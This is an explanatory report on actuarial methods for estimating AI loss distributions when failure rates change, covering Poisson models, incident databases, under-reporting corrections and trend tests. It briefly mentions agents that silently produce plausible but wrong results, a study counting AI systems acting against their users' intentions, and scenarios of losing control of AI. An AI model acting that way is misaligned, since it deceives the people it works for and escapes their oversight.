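# Estimating loss distributions for AI systems whose failure rates change over time

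## What a loss distribution is and how it can change over time

A loss distribution gives the probability of losses of each size over a given period, usually a year. It can describe either the total of all losses in that period or the largest single loss. For example, the distribution for a company that operates AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision) might include a 4% chance that its worst failure of the year costs more than $500,000 and a 1% chance that it costs more than $1 million.

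Actuaries estimate such distributions for fires, storms and road accidents. They usually fit a probability model to a record of past losses and apply it to the coming year. This works as long as the coming year resembles the years in the record. For AI systems, the coming year is often different because developers release more capable models, operators add or remove safeguards, and use grows quickly. Both the frequency and the cost of failures can change during the period the estimate covers.

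### Who uses the estimate

Insurers need a loss distribution to decide how much capital to hold. In the European Union, the amount depends on one point far out on the distribution. EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, a page of the EU insurance supervisor's rulebook, says that capital must correspond to the Value-at-Risk of the insurer's own funds at a confidence level of 99.5% over one year. This means the insurer must be able to absorb the loss that it has only a 0.5% chance of exceeding in the year, called the 1-in-200 loss. The choice of point is a convention, and Clark, Manghnani and Chang (2025), in *Catastrophe Risk*, a chapter of the International Actuarial Association's handbook, note that insurers in the United States use the 1-in-100 and 1-in-250 losses instead.

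Developers must instead decide how widely to release a model. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose using expected harm to inform that decision. For each way of misusing a model, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and by the harm per success. They then multiply the harm that AI adds by a factor that depends on how the model is released: 1 for public access through the developer's own servers, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights, which anyone can download and modify. They describe their parameter values as illustrative and say that the calculation does not by itself decide a release. Developers do not currently use this approach. Their safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do rather than for the resulting risk, as *A Methodology for Quantitative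 AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out. Expected harm is also only the average of the loss distribution, which alone does not give the probability of an event large enough to count as catastrophic under two recent state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people or damage above $1 billion.

Governments planning for disasters mostly use estimates that are coarser than a full loss distribution. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Expected Annual Loss* multiplies exposure by the annual frequency of a hazard and by the share of value that past events destroyed. British planners write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each hazard. The UK Government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) scores each scenario from 1 to 5 for its likelihood over the next five years and again for its impact, a method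 close to that of the country's National Risk Register. This produces a single point for each hazard rather than a distribution. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), a ministerial answer to Parliament, describes a separate government register of AI risks that includes scenarios in which people lose control of AI systems.

### The standard model, step by step

Actuaries usually estimate the number of losses separately from the size of each loss. The compound Poisson model, illustrated below with an invented company, is the simplest way to combine the two.

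The company's agents complete 2 million tasks a year. This is its exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could occur. Two tasks in every million end in a harmful failure, which is the rate per use. Multiplying the exposure by the rate per use gives the failure rate, λ (lambda), of 4 harmful failures a year.

The model then needs a rule for how failures arrive. Parodi, Thrumble and colleagues (2024), in *Loss modelling from first principles*, set out the assumptions of the basic version, the stationary Poisson process. The numbers of failures in two separate intervals are independent of each other. The probability of a given number depends only on the length of the interval and not on when it starts, which is what "stationary" means. And two failures never happen at the same instant. From these assumptions it follows that the probability of exactly k failures in a period of length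 τ is

P(N = k) = e^(−λτ) (λτ)^k / k!

and that both the mean and the variance of the count equal λτ. With λ = 4, the invented company has a 1.8% chance of a year without any failure and a 5% chance of a year with eight or more.

Each failure also has a severity, Z, the size of the loss it causes. Suppose that every failure at the company costs at least $50,000 and that larger losses become rarer according to a power law:

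P(Z > x) = (50,000 / x)^α

The exponent α, called the tail index, sets how fast the probability of larger losses falls, so a lower α means a heavier tail. With α = 2, doubling a loss threshold cuts the probability of exceeding it to a quarter, and one failure in a hundred costs more than $500,000. The average failure costs $100,000.

If n failures occur in the year, the total loss is S = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₙ. The number of failures and the size of each loss are both random, and the model treats them as independent. The expected loss, the average total over many such years, is therefore the failure rate times the average severity, or 4 × $100,000 = $400,000.

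Averages are of limited use for setting capital, so the 1-in-200 loss is used instead. For the largest single failure, it has a simple formula. The number of failures costing more than x follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ(50,000 / x)^α, so the probability of no such failure is exp(−λ(50,000 / x)^α). Setting this probability to 99.5% and solving for x gives $1.41 million. The 1-in-200 loss for the year's total is somewhat higher because it includes the other failures, and analysts usually find it by simulation. Clark and colleagues observe that the curves for the largest loss and the yearly total typically converge in the upper tail when events are rare and severe.

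The 1-in-200 loss is the threshold for the worst 0.5% of years, but it doesn't measure how bad those years get. Expected shortfall is the average loss across those years. For the company's largest failure, expected shortfall is $2.83 million, twice the 1-in-200 loss.

These measures do not respond equally to a change in the risk, as the invented company's figures show:

| Change | Expected loss | 1-in-200 largest failure | Expected shortfall, largest failure |
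|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | $1.41 million | $2.83 million |
| Failure rate doubles | $800,000 | $2.00 million | $4.00 million |
| Every loss doubles | $800,000 | $2.82 million | $5.65 million |
| Tail index falls from 2 to 1.5 | $600,000 | $4.30 million | $12.9 million |

The heavier tail adds less to the expected loss than either doubling does, but it triples the 1-in-200 figure. An insurer that tracked only the company's average loss would wrongly rank the heavier tail below both doublings.

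The model's assumptions overlap with insurers' criteria for an insurable risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), building on criteria from 1982, lists random losses, assessable probability and severity, independence between losses, and a bounded maximum loss. Independence is the doubtful criterion for AI. It fails when losses have a common cause, meaning one defect or event that produces several failures at once. Parodi and colleagues cite cyber losses that follow a weakness in an operating system. A defect in an AI model that many companies use could have the same effect.

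### Letting the rate move

Nothing in the arithmetic requires λ to stay the same all year. Write it as λ(t), a rate that depends on time. The expected number of failures in a year is then the area under the rate curve:

Λ = ∫₀¹ λ(t) dt

Suppose the invented company's rate rises in a straight line from 2 a year in January to 6 a year in December. The area under the line is 4, so the expected count is the same as with a constant rate of 4. If the line continues, the rate climbs from 6 to 10 over the following year and the expected count is 8. A forecaster who used last year's 4 again would predict only half the expected count. As long as the path of the rate is known, the count still follows a Poisson distribution, now with mean Λ. This model of independent events whose rate varies over time in a specified way is called a non-homogeneous Poisson process.

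A system's loss distribution changes with its use, capability and safeguards. More use creates more opportunities for failure. A more capable model can fail less often per use, but its capability also leads people to give it more consequential tasks, so each failure may cause a larger loss. Safeguards, the technical measures and procedures meant to stop an AI system from causing harm, reduce the failure rate or severity until someone removes or bypasses them.

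These changes can affect losses in opposite directions. If use grows 4.5-fold while the rate per use halves, failures still rise 2.25-fold, from 4 a year to 9 in the invented company. If the cost of every failure also doubles, the company's expected loss rises from $400,000 to $1.8 million and its 1-in-200 largest failure from $1.41 million to $4.24 million. To keep the number of failures level despite that growth in use, the rate per use would have to fall by 78%. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) presents indices in which AI use grew at about that pace from 2023 to 2025, while incidents roughly doubled each year.

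A trend is a lasting, gradual change in the failure rate or in severity, such as a slow rise as use grows. A shock is an abrupt departure from the trend, which may fade or persist. For example, attackers might discover a new way to manipulate the company's agents, raising the failure rate from 4 to 20 a year. If the company fixes the weakness within a month, the shock is a pulse that adds about 1.3 expected failures. If the jump comes in the middle of the year and the rate stays at 20, the shock is a level shift that adds 8 expected failures that year and 16 the next. A shock can also be a slope change, which is a lasting change in how fast the rate grows or falls. In the first days after a jump, a pulse and a level shift look identical in the data, though they imply very different losses for the following year.

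### Three kinds of uncertainty

Even someone who knew the failure rate exactly could not predict how many failures would occur in the year, because the number varies randomly. This random variation is why there is a 5% chance of eight or more failures when the expected count is four. A longer record of past failures does not remove it.

In practice nobody knows the rate exactly, which adds uncertainty about parameters. Suppose the invented company's expected count for next year is either 2 or 6, with equal probability. The average is still 4, but the chance of eight or more failures rises from 5% to 13%. Parodi and colleagues show that the variance of the count equals the mean of the expected count Λ plus the variance of Λ. In this example the variance is 4 + 4 = 8, double the Poisson figure. The extra spread comes from ignorance of the rate rather than from the process that produces the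 failures, so a better estimate of the rate would shrink it.

Uncertainty about the model is harder to quantify. In the earlier example, the rate that rises from 2 to 6 over the year might have followed a straight line or grown by a constant percentage each month. The expected counts for that year are 4 and 3.6, which are too close to distinguish using one year's record. For the following year, they are 8 and 10.9. Estimates of nuclear power risk have diverged in a similar way. According to Trout and colleagues, early insurers put serious reactor incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the period put them at one in 20,000. A later study found the insurers' figure to be of the right order of magnitude. For similar reasons, Clark and colleagues advise reading the loss curves of catastrophe models as "fuzzy areas", even for earthquakes and hurricanes, where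 the underlying physics is at least partly understood.

### Why AI strains methods built on stable records

Actuarial methods can cope with a distribution that changes slowly, because last year's losses are still a fair guide to next year's. Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for an AI insurance company, argue that AI agents change too fast for this. Policyholders alter their systems and safeguards between the start of a policy and its renewal, and the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months. A company that buys cover in January and replaces its underlying model in May spends most of the policy year running a system that the insurer never assessed. The argument favours the lead author's company, which sells a different kind of underwriting, but evidence from cyber insurance, the nearest precedent, supports it. *Cyber Insurance* (2024), a study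 by Weber, Scherer and colleagues for the EU's cybersecurity agency, found that past data may not describe future cyber risks, and that detecting a break in a series from data alone requires a long series, which AI insurers do not have. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) sets its loss sizes by scenario because systematic claim histories for AI agents do not yet exist. For rare, severe harms, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that expert judgement may have to stand in for the missing data, though the limits of such judgement in this field remain underexplored.

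## Counting incidents and measuring use

The standard model requires a count of failures and a measure of use, and the previous section assumed both for its invented company. An analyst working with real AI systems has to decide what to count, then allow for failures that go unrecorded.

### What counts as one loss

Existing sources count different things. The AI Incident Database, a public collection to which anyone can submit reports, covers "harms or near harms" from AI systems in use. Court records cover allegations, whether or not a judge later upholds them. The types of harm also differ. In RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), misinformation dominates the incidents, while lawsuits in the United States concentrate on intellectual property. An analyst who took the frequency of losses from incident reports and their average cost from lawsuits would be combining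 figures for different kinds of events.

Incident counts also depend on how large a part AI must play in a loss for it to be included. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) summarises a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial, which separates losses that an AI system causes directly from losses in which AI is one factor among several, crimes that AI makes easier, and outages that cost more because a business depends on AI. An insurer pricing cover for agents' mistakes would count only the direct losses, while a bank planning for fraud would need to count the crimes that AI makes easier.

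The count also depends on the threshold, which is the smallest loss the analyst includes. The invented company has four failures a year that cost at least $50,000, one a year that costs at least $100,000, and one every 25 years that costs at least $500,000. A fixed threshold can also make a change in severity look like a change in frequency. If the cost of every failure doubles, all four failures cost at least $100,000, and the count at that threshold rises from one to four a year even though the agents fail no more often.

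When one defect harms many people, the failure count depends on whether each defect or each victim is counted. According to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), the AI Incident Database treats an event that closely resembles an earlier incident in its causes and harms as a "variant" of it. A count of incidents would leave out these variants, whereas a count of complaints might include every victim. The choice matters a great deal for the loss distribution. Suppose the company's four expected failures a year all come from defects that appear on average once every two and a half years and harm ten customers each. The expected count is still four, but the chance of a year without any failure rises from 1.8% to 67%, and the chance of ten or more failures rises from 0.8% to 33%. Counting each defect as one event preserves the model's assumption that events are independent, and the number of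 victims then becomes part of the severity. Insurance policies settle this with an aggregation clause, which states when several losses count as one. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers specify in it what the losses must have in common.

Road safety statisticians divide deaths by miles driven. AI has no agreed equivalent of miles driven, and analysts have used numbers of users, messages and tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), as well as spending. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes using a single monitored episode, which links the customer, the task and the log of the agent's actions, because a model that is harmless in a test environment can be ruinous in a financial workflow. In a simulated portfolio, prices based only on the product missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per episode, against $569 for prices based on the whole episode.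 The simulation follows the paper's own rules for assigning losses, so it doesn't establish how much the choice of unit matters in a real portfolio. Outsiders rarely have such logs. Trout and colleagues note that the companies that build and run agents keep detailed records of their own failures but do not pool them.

### From failures to recorded incidents

Whatever the unit, an incident record contains only the failures that someone noticed and reported. A simple observation model makes this explicit:

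recorded incidents = exposure × rate per use × probability of detection × probability of reporting

Detection here means that someone notices the harm and recognises an AI system as its cause. Reporting means that a detected failure reaches the record. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) divides the same path into six filters: someone must be able to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, make a record that survives, and disclose it, and the report must then be picked up by a database and fall within that database's scope. The pass rates multiply, so if each filter let through 80% of failures, only 26% would reach the database.

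An invented example shows how this affects a trend. A register collects reports from 300 companies like the one in the previous section. In January their agents together complete 50 million tasks and fail harmfully in two per million, or 100 tasks. The companies detect 40% of these failures and report half of those they detect, so the register receives 20 incident reports.

| Change | Actual failures | Recorded incidents |
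|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 |
| Use doubles | 200 | 40 |
| Rate per use doubles | 200 | 40 |
| Companies detect 80% of failures | 100 | 40 |
| Companies report every failure they detect | 100 | 40 |
| Rate per use halves and companies detect 80% | 50 | 20 |

Four different changes can each double the number of recorded incidents, but only a higher incident rate per use means that the agents have become less safe. If the rate per use halves while detection doubles, the number of recorded incidents stays the same even though the agents have become safer.

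An incident record shows the trend in failures accurately if the share it misses stays constant. A register that always captures 20% of failures understates their number fivefold but still shows their growth rate accurately. Changes in detection or reporting over time would distort the trend used for forecasting, and there are good reasons to think both do change.

Agent failures are difficult to detect because they are often silent. Trout and colleagues describe agents that appear to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results. As companies improve their monitoring, they will find more of these failures, so recorded failures will increase even if the agents do not get worse. Changes in how insurers classify losses can also affect the count. IT-Online reports that insurers may record AI losses under cyber, product liability or directors' and officers' cover, so a new claims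 code for AI could make AI losses appear to surge.

Incident reporting depends heavily on the press. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that databases built on media coverage miss unreported incidents and contain too many from large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) finds a similar problem in three public databases of incidents involving children. Sudden, alarming events are easily recorded, but harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event to report. Confidentiality keeps other cases from being counted, including in *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which used posts on X to count cases of AI systems acting against their users' intentions.

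These gaps can widen or narrow. Growing public interest in AI brings more coverage, but journalists lose interest in a type of failure once it becomes routine. Trout and colleagues suspect that the second effect is much stronger in the AI Incident Database. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes the first legal requirements for companies to report serious incidents to authorities. Each new requirement, by contrast, will raise the number of reports even if the systems don't change. An analyst should mark the date of each requirement on the incident record before fitting a trend to it.

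### Correcting for late reports

Even failures that reach the record may take months to get there, so the most recent months look better than they were. Insurers deal with the same problem when they set money aside for claims "incurred but not yet reported", and their correction works for incident records too.

The table below shows the invented register at the end of June. Each row follows one month's failures as the reports come in. For simplicity, no report takes longer than three months to arrive.

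| Month of failure | Reported in Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Total so far | Estimated final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 | | | 20 | 20 |
| February | | 9 | 6 | 5 | 2 | | 22 | 22 |
| March | | | 10 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 26 | 26 |
| April | | | | 12 | 8 | 6 | 26 | 29 |
| May | | | | | 13 | 11 | 24 | 34 |
| June | | | | | | 15 | 15 | 38 |

Incidents have nearly doubled since January, although in the totals so far they appear to peak in spring and then fall by 42%.

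The correction, which actuaries call the chain-ladder method, uses the older months to estimate how much a count grows after the month of failure. For January to May combined, the register held 52 reports at the end of the month of failure and 92 one month later, a growth factor of 92/52 = 1.77. The same calculation gives 1.28 for the following month and 1.11 for the one after that. June's 15 reports are multiplied by all three factors, which gives 15 × 1.77 × 1.28 × 1.11, or about 38. May's 24 are multiplied by the last two factors, and April's 26 by only the last.

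The June estimate is sensitive to small changes in the count, because each additional report received would raise it by 2.5. It also assumes the pattern of delay has not changed. In the older months, about 40% of reports arrived in the month of failure. If a new deadline had raised that share to 60% in June, the 15 reports would imply a final total of 25, and the estimates would show no growth since April.

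Real delays can be much longer than three months. Trout and colleagues point out that lawsuits often resolve months or years after the incident and that many end in private settlements. This is a problem for AI because forecasters most want to know about the latest systems, which have the least complete records.

### The incident-to-usage index

The most detailed public attempt to compare incidents with use is in an appendix to the report by Trout and colleagues, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company published in July 2026 with co-authors from insurers, AI developers and universities. They wanted an equivalent for AI of deaths per mile driven. No source provides one directly, so they built one index for incidents and another for use, both covering 2023 to 2025. For each index, they divided each data series by its 2023 value and averaged the results, so an index value of 3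 means three times the 2023 level.

The incident index combines four series:

- Incidents in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI.
- OpenAI's disclosures, an average of the notices it received under the EU's Digital Services Act, the moderation measures it took on its own initiative, and its reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.
- Anthropic's disclosures, an average of the accounts it banned and its reports to the same center.
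- Lawsuits over generative or frontier AI. Starting from 415 entries in a George Washington University database, the authors removed four duplicates and kept 173 suits from the three years.

The usage index combines five data series: monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily messages to ChatGPT, tokens processed across providers, and businesses' spending on access to AI models. Spending counts twice, to offset the other series' emphasis on consumers.

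Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index rose 3.77-fold and the usage index 19.26-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell to 19.6% of their 2023 level. The authors then repeated the calculation, leaving out one series at a time.

| 2025 value (2023 = 1, or 100%) | All series | Lowest with one series left out | Highest with one series left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident index | 3.77 | 2.54 (without OpenAI) | 5.94 (without AI Incident Database) |
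| Usage index | 19.26 | 15.13 (without Gemini users) | 33.58 (without ChatGPT weekly users) |
| Incidents per unit of use | 19.6% | 11.2% (without ChatGPT weekly users) | 30.9% (without AI Incident Database) |

The ratio also fell in 35 of the 36 versions that left out two series. The exception left out the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, and its incident index rose to 145.8. The authors attribute this to missing data. OpenAI's disclosures cover only part of 2023, and for that year Anthropic has no figure for banned accounts and made no reports to the center. The comparison with 2023 therefore depends heavily on the two series left out in that version.

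These tests show that the fall does not depend on any single source, but they cannot rule out a bias that affects several sources at once. In the observation model, recorded incidents divided by use equal the rate per use multiplied by the probabilities of detection and reporting, so a fall in any of the three would lower the ratio. For the entire fall to be an artefact of recording, a failure in 2025 would need to be about one-fifth as likely to enter the record as a failure in 2023. That is a large change, but a smaller one would be enough if the usage index overstates the growth in tasks, as it may because newer models use many more tokens to reason through a problem. For example, the whole improvement would disappear if the chance of recording halved and the number of tasks grew only 7.5-fold. Other biases inflate the incident index, because AI companies that invest in detection find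 more violations and their disclosures include harms they prevented.

Trout and colleagues stress that three annual data points cannot establish a statistical trend and that the incident index mixes actual harms with thwarted misuse and untested legal claims. The index also doesn't measure the size of losses, which matters because they argue in the same report that the largest losses are growing. They call the result directional, which seems right. It is reasonable evidence that use has grown faster than recorded incidents, but weak evidence about how much safer an individual task has become. It is weaker still for business agents, because most of the usage series track consumers.

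The publisher's commercial interest in AI insurance also matters. The company has backing from the Lloyd's of London marketplace, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) mentions industry critics who consider the report's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to promote new insurance products. The falling ratio is more reassuring than those warnings, but it also serves the publisher's business, because an insurer has to persuade the market both that AI is dangerous enough to need insurance and that the risk is low enough to cover.

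### Growth rates in four databases

In *Understanding AI risk*, Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, compared four databases of AI incidents and litigation. He estimated annual growth of 29.7% to 62.2%, depending on the database, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. Incidents would double in about 2.7 years at the lowest rate and 1.4 years at the highest. Over five years, they would grow 3.7-fold or 11-fold, so the choice of database alone changes a five-year forecast by a factor of three.

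Part of that spread probably comes from changes in scope and coverage, because the growth rates would agree if the databases covered the same kinds of failure and each always captured a fixed share of them. Some of it may also be real, since lawsuits and incidents can grow at different rates. Eling cautions that the rates reflect reporting habits, wider adoption and changes in the databases as well as the underlying risk, and warns against reading them as actuarial estimates of loss.

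Even a single database is hard to interpret. In a separate series, the MIT AI Risk Initiative counted 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, according to IT-Online. Annual growth slowed from 72% to 48%. Developers may have made their systems safer, journalists may have lost interest in the subject, or some of the 2025 incidents may not have been reported yet. The annual totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

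Eling's comparison has no measure of use, which also limits what it can show about safeguards. In one of his databases, the rate of physical harm is more than twice as high for systems without human oversight as for fully supervised ones. This must be a share of recorded incidents rather than a rate per task, because an incident database does not record uneventful use. Oversight may well prevent physical harm, but supervisors may also report many minor failures that nobody would notice in an unsupervised system, which would lower the share of incidents that involve physical harm.

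### How the denominator can reverse the conclusion

Dividing incident counts by use is better than ignoring use, but the result depends on the measure of use. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which tracks news coverage, notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. That share is a poor measure of safety because it would also fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' stock prices.

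Trout and colleagues pair incident counts with measures of use, and the results vary widely. The ratio of incidents in the AI Incident Database to businesses' spending on AI models fell to 8.7% of its 2023 level by 2025. But that spending grew 25-fold, and much of it paid for uses that have little to do with the consumer incidents in the numerator. Only one pairing takes both numbers from the same provider. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025 while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell only to 87.5% of its 2024 level. This comparison covers a single year, and Trout and colleagues suggest that better detection may explain why the ratio fell so little. Still, its numerator and denominator are the best matched of any pairing, and it shows by far the smallest improvement.

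In the invented register, the choice of denominator changes the direction of the result. Suppose that between January and June the number of companies grows from 300 to 360, the number of tasks rises from 50 million to 125 million, and the average task lengthens from 6 minutes to 12. Using the corrected counts of 20 and 38 incidents:

| Denominator | January | June | Change in incidents per unit |
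|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 300 | 360 | up 58% |
| Tasks | 50 million | 125 million | down 24% |
| Hours of agent operation | 5 million | 25 million | down 62% |

All three figures are correct. An insurer that charges every company the same premium faces 58% more incidents per policy, even though incidents per task have fallen. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend tying premiums to the volume of use. A developer asking whether its agents have become more reliable would look at incidents per task or per hour. With the uncorrected June count of 15, even incidents per company would seem to have fallen by more than a third.

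The best denominator for forecasting is one that failures grow in proportion to. The number of tasks often doesn't meet this condition, because the mix of work changes as use grows. Some companies automate their riskiest or most valuable work first and add routine work later, while others do the reverse. If failures grew with the 0.7th power of the number of tasks, a 2.5-fold increase in tasks would produce 1.9 times as many failures, which is the increase the register shows. The 24% fall in failures per task would then reflect the easier work that companies had added, and an analyst who projected it forward as a safety improvement would underestimate losses as soon as the mix of work changed. Comparing companies within a single month provides a partial check. If companies that run twice as many tasks report far fewer than twice as many incidents, either tasks alone are a poor measure of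 exposure or the larger companies report a smaller share of their incidents.

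## Modelling a failure rate that rises or falls

To forecast failures, an analyst needs past failure counts, a measure of past use, and a formula for how the failure rate changes over time. Engineers have used such formulas for machines since the 1960s and for software since the 1970s, and actuaries apply related ones to insurance claims.

To compare the formulas, suppose an insurer covers many companies that use AI agents and logs every loss above $1 million. After correction for late reports, its counts for eight successive quarters are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, a total of 24 losses.

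### A constant rate and how to test it

The simplest formula is a constant rate, λ(t) = λ. We estimate it by dividing the number of losses by the length of the record, which here gives 3 a quarter. This is the stationary Poisson process of the standard model, and it can be reasonable over a few months in which neither the systems nor their use changes much. NIST's handbook *Assessing Product Reliability* lists it with the power-law and exponential-law processes among the basic models for repairable systems.

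The counts rise from 1 to 6, which looks like an obvious trend. Comparing their variance (3.4) with their mean (3) doesn't reveal it, because the comparison ignores the order of the quarters. The two values are close enough to fit a Poisson process with a constant rate.

The Laplace test uses the order. If the rate is constant, the dates of the losses scatter evenly over the record, as Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, explains. The test measures how far the average date lies from the midpoint:

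U = (t̄ − T/2) / (T / √(12n))

Here t̄ is the average time of a loss, T is the length of the record and n is the number of losses. The invented record has only quarterly counts, so the calculation places each loss in the middle of its quarter. The average time of a loss is then 5.29 quarters, which is later than the record's midpoint of 4. The denominator is 8/√288 = 0.47, so U is about 2.7. If the rate were constant, U would be at least this far from zero, in either direction, in only about 0.6% of records, so a constant rate is implausible.

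Lindqvist notes that the Laplace test is best for detecting a log-linear rate, which changes by a steady percentage. The Military Handbook test, which uses the logarithms of the dates, is best for a power-law rate. It also gives a probability below 1% for the invented record. Both tests are meant to detect a rate that moves in one direction. *Adaptive tests of homogeneity for a Poisson process* (2009) cites a comparison of six tests in which the Laplace test was one of the two preferable tests, but warns that such tests are designed for rising rates. If losses rose for a year and then fell back symmetrically, the average date would stay in the middle and U would be close to zero.

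A high U shows only that the losses did not come from a Poisson process with a constant rate. According to Lindqvist, the test can mislead when the average rate is steady but the gaps between failures are more irregular than in a Poisson process, for instance because failures cluster. The Lewis–Robinson test corrects for this by dividing U by the coefficient of variation of the gaps (their standard deviation divided by their mean), which is 1 for a Poisson process with a constant rate. If the true coefficient were 1.5, the invented record's U would fall to 1.8, below the usual threshold of 1.96.

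The result also depends on how the analyst measures time. Lindqvist points out that "time" in these models can be hours of operation, cycles or kilometres. Suppose the companies' agents completed 40% more tasks each quarter, slightly slower growth than that of AI use in the index by Trout and colleagues. If the analyst measured time in tasks completed, U would be about −0.7, which is no evidence of a trend in losses per task.

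### A rate that changes by a steady percentage

A log-linear rate has the formula

λ(t) = exp(a + bt)

The rate is always positive, and each quarter multiplies it by e^b. To take account of use, the analyst multiplies the formula by the exposure in each quarter, E(t), so that

log(expected count) = log E(t) + a + bt

The term log E(t) is an offset, meaning its coefficient is fixed at 1, so doubling use doubles the expected failures. Leaving out the offset would make b measure growth in the number of failures instead of growth in the rate per use.

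Poisson regression finds the values of a and b that make the observed counts most probable. In this model, those values give fitted counts with the same total and the same average date as the observed counts. Without an offset, the invented record gives a slope b of 0.264 per quarter, or growth of 30% a quarter. The doubling time is log 2 / b, about eight months.

The standard error of b is about 0.10, so the 95% range for the slope is about 0.07 to 0.46, which corresponds to doubling times between roughly 4.5 and 30 months. The Laplace test gave strong evidence that the rate is rising, but 24 losses are too few to establish how fast. With the same pattern of growth, halving the standard error would take about four times as many losses.

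An offset changes the slope but doesn't make it more precise. If tasks grow by 40% a quarter, b falls from 0.264 to −0.07, so the rate per task appears to fall by 7% a quarter. The 95% range runs from a fall of 23% to a rise of 13%. The insurer can be confident that large losses are becoming more frequent, but it can't tell whether the agents are becoming safer.

In *An extreme value approach for modeling Operational Risk losses depending on covariates*, Hofert, Chavez-Demoulin and Embrechts (2014) used the same kind of regression on 1,387 publicly reported events since 1980 in which failed processes, people or systems cost businesses money. They found a constant rate inadequate, then compared a straight line in time for log λ with flexible curves and chose a curve. Their record was long enough to show that growth had not been steady, but eight quarters of data are too few to show this. They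 attributed the rising number of events "probably" to reporting bias.

### The power-law process

The power-law process came from engineers who were testing equipment and repairing each fault they found. ReliaSoft's *Duane Model*, part of a software vendor's reference guide, describes a 1962 report by J. T. Duane on failures of different systems during development. Duane plotted the average time between failures against total operating time, with both on logarithmic scales, and the points fell on a straight line. This implies that the expected number of failures by time t is

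N(t) = ct^β

and that the failure rate is cβt^(β−1). The constant c sets the scale. The rate falls if β is below 1, stays constant if β equals 1 and rises if β is above 1. With β = 0.5, for example, operating time has to quadruple before the expected number of failures doubles.

Duane's line described the average course of failures but not the random variation around it. Larry Crow, working on US Army systems, modelled that variation by treating the failures as a non-homogeneous Poisson process. ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* explains that this allows analysts to use statistical procedures with the model. In a repairable system, the process also implies what Lindqvist calls minimal repair, in which each repair returns the system to its condition just before the failure. This assumption suits a large machine in which a mechanic replaces one small part.

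For the invented record, β is about 1.87, with a standard error of 0.40. The table compares the fitted counts.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses in the invented record | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Constant rate | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Log-linear rate | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| Power-law rate | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.3 |

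The invented record is 1.4 times as probable under the log-linear fit as under the power-law fit, which is too small a difference to choose between them. But their forecasts for the following year differ considerably, because the log-linear rate keeps growing by 30% a quarter while the power-law rate rises in almost a straight line.

The power law also requires a starting date. The calculation above sets t = 0 at the start of the record. If the agents had already been in use for a year by then, the same eight counts would give a β of about 3.1. Moving the starting date in the log-linear model changes a but not the growth rate. For an AI system, the starting date could be the first release of the product, the release of its current model or the day the insurer began to keep records, so the log-linear rate is usually the safer default.

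### Software models that count down the faults

Software reliability growth models start from the faults in a program rather than from the shape of the failure curve. *Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models* (2020) describes an early model by Jelinski and Moranda, in which a program starts with a fixed number of faults and each adds the same constant amount to the failure rate. Every failure reveals one fault, which programmers remove, so the rate falls by that amount after each failure.

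Goel and Okumoto turned this idea into a non-homogeneous Poisson process. If N is the number of failures expected over unlimited time and φ is the rate at which each fault causes a failure, the expected number of failures by time t is

m(t) = N(1 − e^(−φt))

*A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) lists the assumptions: each fault causes failures at the same constant rate φ, and programmers remove each fault instantly and perfectly. With N faults at the start, the failure rate is Nφe^(−φt), which is log-linear with slope −φ. The model adds a finite total number of faults. For example, a hypothetical program with 40 faults and a φ of 0.25 per quarter would have about 8.8 failures in its first quarter and 34.6 in its first two years, leaving about 5.4 faults.

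The model cannot describe the invented record, because it only allows the failure rate to fall. Versions with an S-shaped m(t) allow the rate to rise and then fall. They can fit eight rising quarters by placing the peak in the future, but the data contain almost no information about when that peak would come.

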